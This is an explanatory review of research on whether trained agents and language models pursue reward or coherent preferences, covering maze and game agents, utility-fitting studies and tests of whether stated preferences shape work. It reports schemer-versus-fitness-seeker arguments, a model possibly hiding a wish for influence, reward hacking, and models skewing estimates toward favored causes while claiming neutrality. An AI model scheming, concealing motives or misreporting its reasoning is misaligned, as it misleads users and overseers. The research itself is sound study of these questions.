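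Redwood Research gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers, models that simply want to do well in training, rather than schemers, which want to do well because it serves a long-term goal. A schemer has to keep working out that doing well serves its goal. If this extra step never changes what it does, training may remove it and leave a fitness-seeker. High reward alone can't confirm this argument about which motives training is likely to leave.

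Redwood Research discusses what it calls an *honest test* for telling some of these motives apart. Developers put a model in an isolated environment, give it control of its own training, and tell it truthfully what is happening. The model can set its reward to the maximum, but it has reason to think that developers won't release it if it does.

| What the model wants | What it would do if it believed the developers |
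|---|---|
| Reward for the episode | Take the reward |
| Return on the current action | Take the reward if the current action can secure it |
| Influence after release | Refuse, to avoid being removed |
| A long-term goal that requires influence | Probably refuse, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrower things | Depends on which drives the offer triggers |

If a model took the reward, that would be fairly good evidence that it wanted reward, particularly if it did so in many different settings. A refusal would be much harder to interpret. The model might care about its task, or it might want influence and be hiding this. It might also want reward but expect the developers to interrupt it and train it to stop. If developers train each model that takes the reward until it refuses, they may get one that no longer wants reward, or one that has learned not to believe them.

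## Tests on agents trained in mazes and games

In a simple video game, researchers know every reward an agent has received. They can move whatever earned the reward and see where the agent goes.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. The agent practiced on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

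For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place in each level. The agent still avoided obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what earned it reward.

An agent can also pick up a coin by accident, because the coin is often in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, and a simple baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by chance. Their agent got the coin more often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

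In every training level, going to the coin and going to the right earned the same reward. The agent was in the same position as the cleaning robot that had only binned trash in blue rooms. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents could find coins anywhere after training on levels where the coins were spread over only the rightmost fifth.

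Langosco and colleagues could check whether the agent was seeking reward but mistaken about where it was, because they used an actor-critic method, in which the critic estimates future reward but doesn't choose the moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. These results fit a mistaken reward-seeker. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent that went wherever the critic's estimate was highest would have stopped at the wall. Past reward had therefore produced a tendency to run right that didn't match the network's estimates of reward.

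Past reward doesn't fully explain what an agent learns, either. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. During training, seeking lines would have earned the same reward as seeking yellow things, so the preference for color must have come from the network or the training method.

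An agent can also learn to pursue a cue that matches the reward imperfectly. In a third game, the agent used keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it was nearly always worth getting another key. The test reversed this ratio. The agent collected every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

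This is some evidence against the argument that small mismatches between a cue and the reward are enough to make training favor reward. The evidence isn't strong, because the argument was about systems that understand the world well, and nothing suggests that these agents had any concept of reward.

### A network that looks for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of Langosco's networks for the context-dependent motives that shard theory predicts. Turner supervised the project. The network had been trained to find cheese that was always in a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. The researchers then tested it with cheese placed anywhere in the maze.

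In about 5,200 mazes where the path to the cheese splits off from the path to the top-right corner, the network reached the cheese 71 percent of the time and often headed for the corner otherwise. A prediction based on three distances was right in 82 percent of these mazes, compared with 71 percent for always guessing "cheese." The network was less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner or far from the split. The straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to matter even among mazes with equally long paths to it, whereas only the length of the path would matter to an agent maximizing its discounted reward.

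The network has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, about halfway through. In 11 of them, the high numbers tracked the cheese's position in the maze. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with numbers from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the split in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

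The researchers also raised one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for spots far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. But it might be a poor learner with one goal. It may always look for cheese, detect it poorly from far away, and fall back on the place where cheese used to be. One of the edits fits this explanation particularly well. The researchers measured how adding cheese to a maze changed the network's activity, then subtracted that change while the network was moving. The network usually behaved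 as if the maze contained no cheese, which could mean that it no longer sought the cheese or that it no longer detected it.

Results from other networks make it less likely that poor detection fully explains the behavior. The researchers examined 13 networks, each trained with cheese placed within an area that ranged from three-by-three to 15-by-15 squares, depending on the network. All 13 were less likely to go for cheese that was farther from the corner, even those that had often found cheese well away from it during training. A more direct test would be to make the cheese larger or brighter, which should stop the networks from favoring the corner if poor detection is the whole problem.

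Under either explanation, a fixed reward for reaching the cheese describes this network's behavior poorly. A reward with extra terms for the corner and the distances would fit, but someone would have to choose those terms after seeing the behavior.

### Scoring how goal-directed an agent is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to score how well a goal predicts what an agent does. They start with an imaginary agent that has the goal and chooses better actions more often than worse ones. They adjust its reliability until it predicts the real agent as well as possible, and then compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision with n possible actions, the score is

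average of [ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n)]

Here p is the probability that the imaginary agent gives to the action the real agent took.

In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The imaginary cheese-seeker that best predicts its behavior also does so 80 percent of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

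We can extend the example by adding a second possible goal, which is to end up on the left:

| What the mouse does | Score for the cheese | Score for the left side |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left scores low when cheese is the only goal considered. A low score therefore doesn't show that an agent has no goal, because nobody may have thought of the right one. MacDermott and colleagues intend the odd result in the last row, where a mouse that never gets any cheese scores as high as one that always does. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse gets or misses the cheese by accident.

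If the possible goals include the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score, as in Dewey's recipe. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as where the agent ends up.

The score also depends on the situations used to measure it. A coin agent that always succeeded in its training levels would score equally well for reaching the coin and for reaching the end. Only levels with the coin away from the end can distinguish the two goals. The score is also lower for easy goals. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area in a small grid world from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score fell because an agent could more easily reach the target by luck.

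Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find conceptual and technical problems with this measure and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The score does depend on a chosen list of goals, but once someone has fixed the list and the situations, anyone who calculates it correctly will get the same answer. Every testable claim about maximization needs such a list, so this dependence isn't unique to the measure.

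A more practical problem is that an agent may fail because it lacks ability or has false beliefs. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues addressed ability by measuring whether language models fully use their abilities on a task. They found that how fully the models use their abilities differs from how well they perform. Checking for false beliefs requires looking inside the network.

### Plans and beliefs inside networks

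In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had no built-in model of the game. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

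The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's activity at each square of the board. One predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own steps. These classifiers did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In one case the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The decoded plans improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves.

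To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never step here" to its activity along the short route, and the pattern for the first step of the long route. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer they edited. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in about 30 percent. Similar edits to the planned route of a box worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random patterns.

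This is good evidence that reward alone can train a network to look ahead. It also matters for Turner's argument about reward, which he limited to model-free methods, because the Sokoban network learned to predict consequences even though it was trained with such a method. We therefore can't tell from the training method whether an agent plans.

The evidence for computed maximization is weaker. The decoded plans consist of directions, and Bush and colleagues didn't report finding a number for how good each route is. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples like the blocked route. The network is also unusually well suited to planning, since its memory has the same layout as the board and it does several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but they say it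 is still unclear whether agents in general learn to plan.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight language model. They gave the model a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. It did well on small, open grids and less well on large ones with many walls.

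The model also picked up useless keys. When the map had a key but no door, it did so in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco's key collector behaved similarly, but nobody has a record of the training that produced the behavior in this model.

Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's internal map of the grid and found that an average of 58 percent of its wrong moves would have been right on that map. They infer that many of its failures come from false beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. How many is uncertain, because two different moves are often equally good on a grid, so some wrong moves would count as right even on an unrelated map. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better overall (87 percent were optimal on it, against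 83 percent on the decoded map).

The evidence for long plans is also weak. Once the model had finished reasoning, a decoder could predict its next move 66 percent of the time, but the best decoder got the first five moves all correct only 7 percent of the time, which is still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. Editing a single layer had changed the Sokoban network's behavior, but it had no effect on the language model's.

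### Rewarding language models in small games

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) rewarded a language model for its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to defect.

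The researchers then gave the model other tasks, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. The model was consistently more selfish than before its training. It also gave more selfish answers on a questionnaire about narcissism.

Rewarding the model in one game thus changed its behavior in others where it had never been rewarded. This doesn't show that the model wanted reward. Keeping imaginary money in the dictator game is different from seeking a high score in training, and the model may have learned to act like a selfish person, a type common in its training text. Training doesn't always have such broad effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, but this generalized to little beyond seeking success or reward where that was fairly easy.

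Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tried to remove such associations by training language models in mazes made of emoji chosen to be neutral, such as a ruler and a card index. Stepping on one emoji brought a reward and stepping on another brought a punishment. The models' pattern of internal activity on the way to the reward was almost exactly the opposite of the pattern on the way to the punishment.

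When Han and colleagues added the punishment pattern to a model's activity during unrelated tasks, the model described itself more negatively, expressed more uncertainty, refused more requests and repeatedly abandoned lines of reasoning. The reward pattern had the opposite effects. Both patterns had the same effects in models with no exposure to the maze. They conclude that training made use of an estimate the model already had of how well it was doing relative to its goals. They call this "functional welfare" and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

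*The Value Axis* (2026) reports a similar signal in another language model, Qwen3-8B. The signal was higher when the model expressed confidence and when it was working with correct rather than corrupted code. Artificially raising the signal made the model correct itself less.

These signals resemble the coin agent's critic. They are evidence that language models track how an attempt is going, but not that the models compare the values of their options, which computed maximization requires. The signals also aren't specific to reward training, because Han and colleagues got most of the same effects when they trained models on examples instead.

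There is even less evidence that the models aim to raise the signal. Han doubts that they favor the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though nobody has studied this rigorously. A model that knowingly did worse at its task to raise the signal would be stronger evidence.

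## Preferences that language models state, and whether they act on them

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, which they can't do with a mouse or a maze-solving network. They have fitted utility functions to the answers, much as economists do with people's choices, and these functions often predict answers left out of the fit. It is much less clear that models act on the same preferences when they carry out tasks.

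### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability that a model picks one outcome over the other.

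They then fitted a *random utility model*, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a value of 0 into a probability of 50 percent, 1 into 84 percent and 2 into 98 percent.

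Suppose three outcomes each have a variance of 0.5, so the formula's denominator is 1. A model picks a parrot over a cactus 84 percent of the time, and a cactus over a pencil 84 percent of the time. Each pair's average utilities must then be 1 apart, and the formula predicts that the model will pick the parrot over the pencil 98 percent of the time. If it usually picks the pencil, no set of averages fits its answers. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the formula could easily fail to fit a model's answers.

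Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent we would expect from coin flips. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", including values that developers didn't intend, such as valuing AI systems' own existence above human well-being.

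They treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but indifference also satisfies that axiom, so a more decisive model isn't necessarily closer to satisfying it. The fall in circular preferences is better evidence. But a model that always picked the longer description would have no circular preferences, and fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little by itself. Later researchers have therefore changed the options, or the way they ask, and checked whether the ranking stays the same.

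### Improving one of the options

Someone who prefers one job to another should still prefer it if its salary rises. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied this idea to outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, changing one feature and keeping the original in the middle. People reviewed the sets, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that each step was an improvement. The researchers kept 100 sets.

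The researchers then paired each version with the same 30 other outcomes and asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. For each set and each other outcome, this produces seven win rates, one for each version. The model passes the test if the rate never falls from one version to the next. Each model took 3,000 of these tests. The researchers ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, so that the model answered immediately, and with reasoning on, so that it could reason in writing first.

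| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, but larger models did not consistently do better, since Mini beat the largest model both times. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the best result of the 16 configurations, 80.1 percent.

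As an example of a failure, suppose A is a good electric generator, A+ is an excellent one, and B is a week's vacation. A model picks A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A, so its preferences form a circle.

When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, with reasoning off, it picked the better one 99 percent of the time, so confusion about which version is better doesn't explain the failures. The inconsistency appeared only when each version was compared with something else.

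Most of the failures were small. In an illustration by Ajayi and colleagues, the win rate rises from 0.10 to 0.90 over the seven versions but dips from 0.50 to 0.48 between the fourth and fifth, which is enough to fail. (In the real data, with 20 answers per pair, the smallest possible dip is 0.05, or one answer.) On average, a curve that never changed direction accounted for about 93 percent of the variation in the win rates. The models responded to the improvements, but not reliably enough to keep every step in order.

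The effect of reasoning is also harder to interpret because a model can pass the test without responding to the improvements. A model that picks B over all seven versions gives them a flat win rate of zero and passes, which can be sensible if B is much better than any generator. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate with reasoning on, but its win rates showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58 percent of tests, the lowest share of any configuration. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the pass rate but made clear upward trends less common. Some of the gain may therefore come from flatter curves rather than better-ordered preferences. Reasoning lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

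*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found evidence that reasoning helps. Models from several families satisfied the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often with reasoning on. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose between sure sums and gambles almost exactly according to their average payoff when it could reason. But when the prompt told it to act mildly afraid, it never gambled. A utility function fitted to its ordinary answers would have predicted its choices under that prompt badly.

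### Ranking moral wrongs

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could rank seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, disloyalty, unfairness and disrespect for authority. They showed each model two one-sentence descriptions and asked which was morally worse. They read the probability the model gave to each answer before it produced one, instead of asking repeatedly.

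Seven kinds of wrongdoing make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote six groups of pairs, from severe wrongs to mild ones, using descriptions that people had already rated, and presented each group in two orders. With five models, this gave them 60 sets of 21 choices. They applied three standards:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the choices, in the sense that the model gave at least a 50 percent probability to the answer the ranking implied for every pair.
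- In 8 sets, it gave at least a 90 percent probability to every such answer.
- In 13 sets, the probabilities could have come from a model that draws on several different rankings, using one on some occasions and another on others.

The last standard isn't simply a looser version of the first. Suppose a model always judges x worse than y, and y worse than z. Every ranking it draws on must then make x worse than z, so it should always judge x worse than z. If it makes that judgment only half the time, a single ranking still fits its choices loosely, but no mixture of rankings can reproduce them.

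Wasson and colleagues see these results as evidence of weak and unstable structure. Yet 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. There are 5,040 ways to rank seven items and about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 questions with two options each, so random answers would fit a ranking only about once in 400 tries. Still, a model that weighed wrongs on one scale should have done better.

The effect of presentation order is more damaging. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. For one group of wrongs, Grok ranked physical harm worst in one order and second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results still changed in three of its six groups.

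Averaging can hide this. In the following example, a model compares three wrongs, and its preferences are circular in both orders:

| | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of judging x worse than y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Probability of judging y worse than z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Probability of judging x worse than z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The averages fit the ranking x, y, z perfectly, although the model did not follow that ranking in either order. Wasson and colleagues found something similar when they averaged each model's answers over all 12 of its sets. Four of the five models then appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For at least three of them, that ranking matched none of the individual sets.

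This is a reason for caution about *Utility Engineering*, which also averages over both orders. But averaging is legitimate if a model favors whichever option comes first by the same amount every time, because it cancels that bias and leaves the underlying preference. Reporting the results for each order as well as the average would let readers tell the two situations apart.

Wasson and colleagues had to keep the models' reasoning turned off because they needed the probabilities of the answer's first word. They also relied on people's judgments of what each description was about and how severe it was, which the models may not share. Relying on those judgments affects what the rankings mean, but not whether a ranking exists.

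### Choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a much narrower choice of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had a stated average return and standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning.

All twelve models preferred portfolios with higher returns and less risk. Their choices were also highly transitive. When two choices implied a third, eleven of the models made the implied choice at least 95 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku made it 86 percent of the time.

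Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function with a fixed form:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures the model's risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30, and another has a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10. The term in parentheses is 1,000 for the first and 125 for the second. Qwen 3 (8B) had a β of about 0.003, which gives values of 7 and 4.6 for the two portfolios, in that order, so it should choose the riskier one. Ministral 3 had a β of about 0.011, which gives −1 and 3.6, so it should choose the safer one.

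For the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read, this function explained between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one portfolio to the other. That is good evidence of as-if maximization, because the function depends on only two listed quantities and can hardly be adjusted to fit odd choices. The evidence covers only portfolios presented in this way.

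The models did worse when the researchers added a third portfolio that was inferior to both others. Under the model of choice that Buchanan and Foster use, this should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. On a scale where 1 means no change, the twelve models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. A score of 0.92 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 means a factor of about 15, which could turn odds of 3 to 1 in favor of one portfolio into 45 to 1 in favor or 5 to 1 against.

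This requirement is stricter than transitivity. Someone who always ranks two portfolios the same way, but hesitates more when the list is longer, would violate it. Buchanan and Foster note that the extra option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred a portfolio rather than which one it preferred, so it would matter mainly when the model was close to indifferent. Most of the models also strongly favored one position on the list. When the two portfolios were identical, some picked the same letter almost every time.

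### Why the tests disagree

The four studies used different options and checked different requirements:

| Study | Options | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 varied outcomes | Avoid circles among three random outcomes | Under 1% circles in the largest models |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 100 outcomes, each in seven versions | Never favor a better version less | 10% to 80% passed, depending on the model |
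| Wasson and colleagues | Seven kinds of wrongdoing | Fit one ranking across 21 pairs | 36 of 60 sets passed |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios | Avoid circles among three portfolios | 86% to 100% consistent |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios | Ignore an inferior third option | Scores from 0.12 to 0.92 out of 1 |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because some tests give a model many more chances to fail. Seven kinds of wrongdoing form 35 groups of three. If each group had an independent 1 percent chance of forming a circle, a model would avoid circles in all 35 only about 70 percent of the time. The chances aren't independent, so this is a rough estimate. Likewise, a model with an 8 percent chance of slipping at each of the six steps between versions would pass the improvement test only about 61 percent of the time. A model that rarely errs on single comparisons could therefore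 still have the much lower pass rates seen in the stricter tests.

How often a model's preferences form a cycle also depends on the options. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are usually far apart in value, so a little inconsistency rarely produces a cycle, but Ajayi and colleagues deliberately compared versions that differed only slightly. Portfolios are also easier to rank consistently than disloyalty and unfairness, because a model can use a simple formula from any finance textbook to rank portfolios and has no such formula for the other two.

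Each test also checks only one or two requirements. A model's choices can be perfectly transitive and still be affected by irrelevant options, and none of these studies applied all the tests to the same outcomes. Together, the studies support a modest version of as-if maximization, in which a single ranking describes most of a model's answers to one kind of question asked in one way. The ranking fits less well when the options are close or the wording changes.

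### Whether a preferred outcome improves a model's work

A utility function fitted to a model's answers would matter much more if it also predicted what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utility functions to each model's choices among outcomes in four areas. Three areas involved saving lives (for example, those of 1,000 people of some nationality or religion, or of 60 giant pandas), and the fourth involved government policies. The functions predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that were not used to fit them.

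The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and named something that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, judged which piece was better.

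Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the result is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect on its own.

Other changes to the prompt did affect the work:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
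|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A plain request for more effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The judges could therefore detect differences in quality, and the models could produce them. Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough to affect the quality of the work. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

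These results are hard to reconcile with a model that maximizes the fitted utility in everything it does. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points but lowers utility by 1 unit. A maximizer makes the effort only if the outcome is worth more than 10 units, so it works harder for an outcome worth 20 than for one worth 5. If effort doesn't lower utility, it does its best for both, and the two pieces are equally good. That could explain the 51.2 percent, but these models improved when asked for more effort, which shouldn't happen if they were already doing their best.

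That argument has a gap, because the request for more effort may have changed the models' criteria for a good entry rather than how hard they tried. When asked for more effort, they wrote longer pieces with rarer words, which the judges tended to prefer. The models could have been making a full effort in every condition, by the criteria they were using at the time.

The models may also not have believed that a sponsor existed. A person who strongly preferred one charity to another wouldn't write a better essay for it if she thought the competition was made up. And most of the less preferred outcomes were still good, since they involved saving lives. Many people who would rather save one group than another would work equally hard for both. Zhou and Ackerman had no human comparison group, so we don't know how large an effect to expect from someone who really had the preferences.

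### Where preferences do affect behavior

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, July 2026) reports several cases in which a model's values appeared to influence its work against the user's wishes. One was an exploratory test of persistence, in which the researchers gave three models a Bitcoin wallet and told them to send a small amount to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up.

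All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others. The researchers separately asked the models how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between this rating and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the evidence is reasonably good for Claude and weak for Gemini.

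Caution could also explain this behavior, without the model wanting some recipients to have the money. Developers train models to be careful about controversial requests, and GPT-5.5 almost always refused to send money to American political parties. The researchers excluded outright refusals from the count, but a milder form of the same caution might lead a model to give up sooner on a recipient it considers questionable.

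Another experiment in *Value Leakage* used a larger set of tests, in which a user asked models for the most accurate estimate possible of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet with a friend that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates toward the side that helped the good cause.

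In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then kept revising its assumptions, which lowered the estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. During these revisions, the summary of its reasoning described the answer as honest and unaffected by the bet. A Qwen model given a similar question openly reasoned that it should aim for an estimate that gave the good cause the money.

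The researchers also asked models to pick at random between two weekend activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 picked activities more often if it had rated them highly in a separate conversation, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation almost disappeared when the model had a tool for flipping a coin. Concern for the users may explain part of the original correlation, because the model's ratings of how good each activity would be for them predicted its picks almost as well as its own preferences did.

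These experiments differ from the writing competition in two ways that could explain the different results. First, a model that changes its estimate decides who gets the donation, and a model that stops trying to send money decides that the recipient gets nothing, whereas an essay only affects the chance of winning a competition. Second, the giraffe experiment set a good cause against a bad one, while Zhou and Ackerman mostly compared good outcomes with each other. When they used harmful outcomes, the work got worse. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks.

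### Generous answers and selfish play

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found a different kind of gap, between models' answers to standard questions about preferences and their play in games. They gave three models 15 sets of choices that measure concern for other people, equality and the environment. The models also played three games in which these concerns could conflict with their own earnings.

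The researchers fitted the same kind of utility function to both. It weights money, equality between the two players, and the environment, and it divides the weight on money between the model's own earnings and its partner's. They also estimated how often a model chose carelessly, repeated its last move or failed to plan ahead, so that they wouldn't mistake poor planning for selfishness.

All three models weighted their own money and their partner's about equally in the 15 sets of choices, but gave almost no weight to their partner's in the games. Suppose that contributing a token to a shared fund returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor, who therefore loses 0.6, and gives the partner 0.8. A player who weights both equally should contribute, since the partner gains more than the contributor loses, while a player who cares only about its own money should keep the token. The models' answers predicted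 the first kind of play, but in every game the models earned more for themselves than their answers predicted. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games.

This held even in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. However, a utility function fitted to one game predicted play in the others with some success, so the models weren't choosing at random. Their play fitted a more selfish utility function than their answers did.

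One possible explanation is that models treat a game as a cue to act as a competitive player whose job is to collect tokens. The researchers' other results are consistent with this. When they told models what to care about, the weights mostly matched the instructions, though more closely in some games than in others. A model told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about using up a shared resource. If a few sentences in a prompt can change a utility function this much, the function describes the model in a particular role and setting rather than in general.

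### Three explanations for the gap

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences they measured don't motivate the models. On this view, a model asked to choose between two outcomes answers consistently, perhaps because its training text contains consistent opinions, but the preference it states doesn't otherwise affect its behavior. This resembles the view that people construct a preference when someone asks for one. Zhou and Ackerman's explanation fits the writing competition well, but it can't be true of every preference that models state if the giraffe estimates reflect a preference for good causes. It may still be true of preferences among nationalities or animal species, which *Value Leakage* did not test.

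A second explanation is that the preferences motivate the models, but too weakly for the competition to detect. The upper end of the confidence interval is a win rate of 53.6 percent, or 3.6 points above chance. A request for effort raised the rate by 26.8 points, so any effect of preferences is probably less than a seventh as large. A weak motive should also have become easier to detect as the gap in utility grew, but it didn't. This makes the explanation less likely for writing quality, unless the models doubted that the prizes were real.

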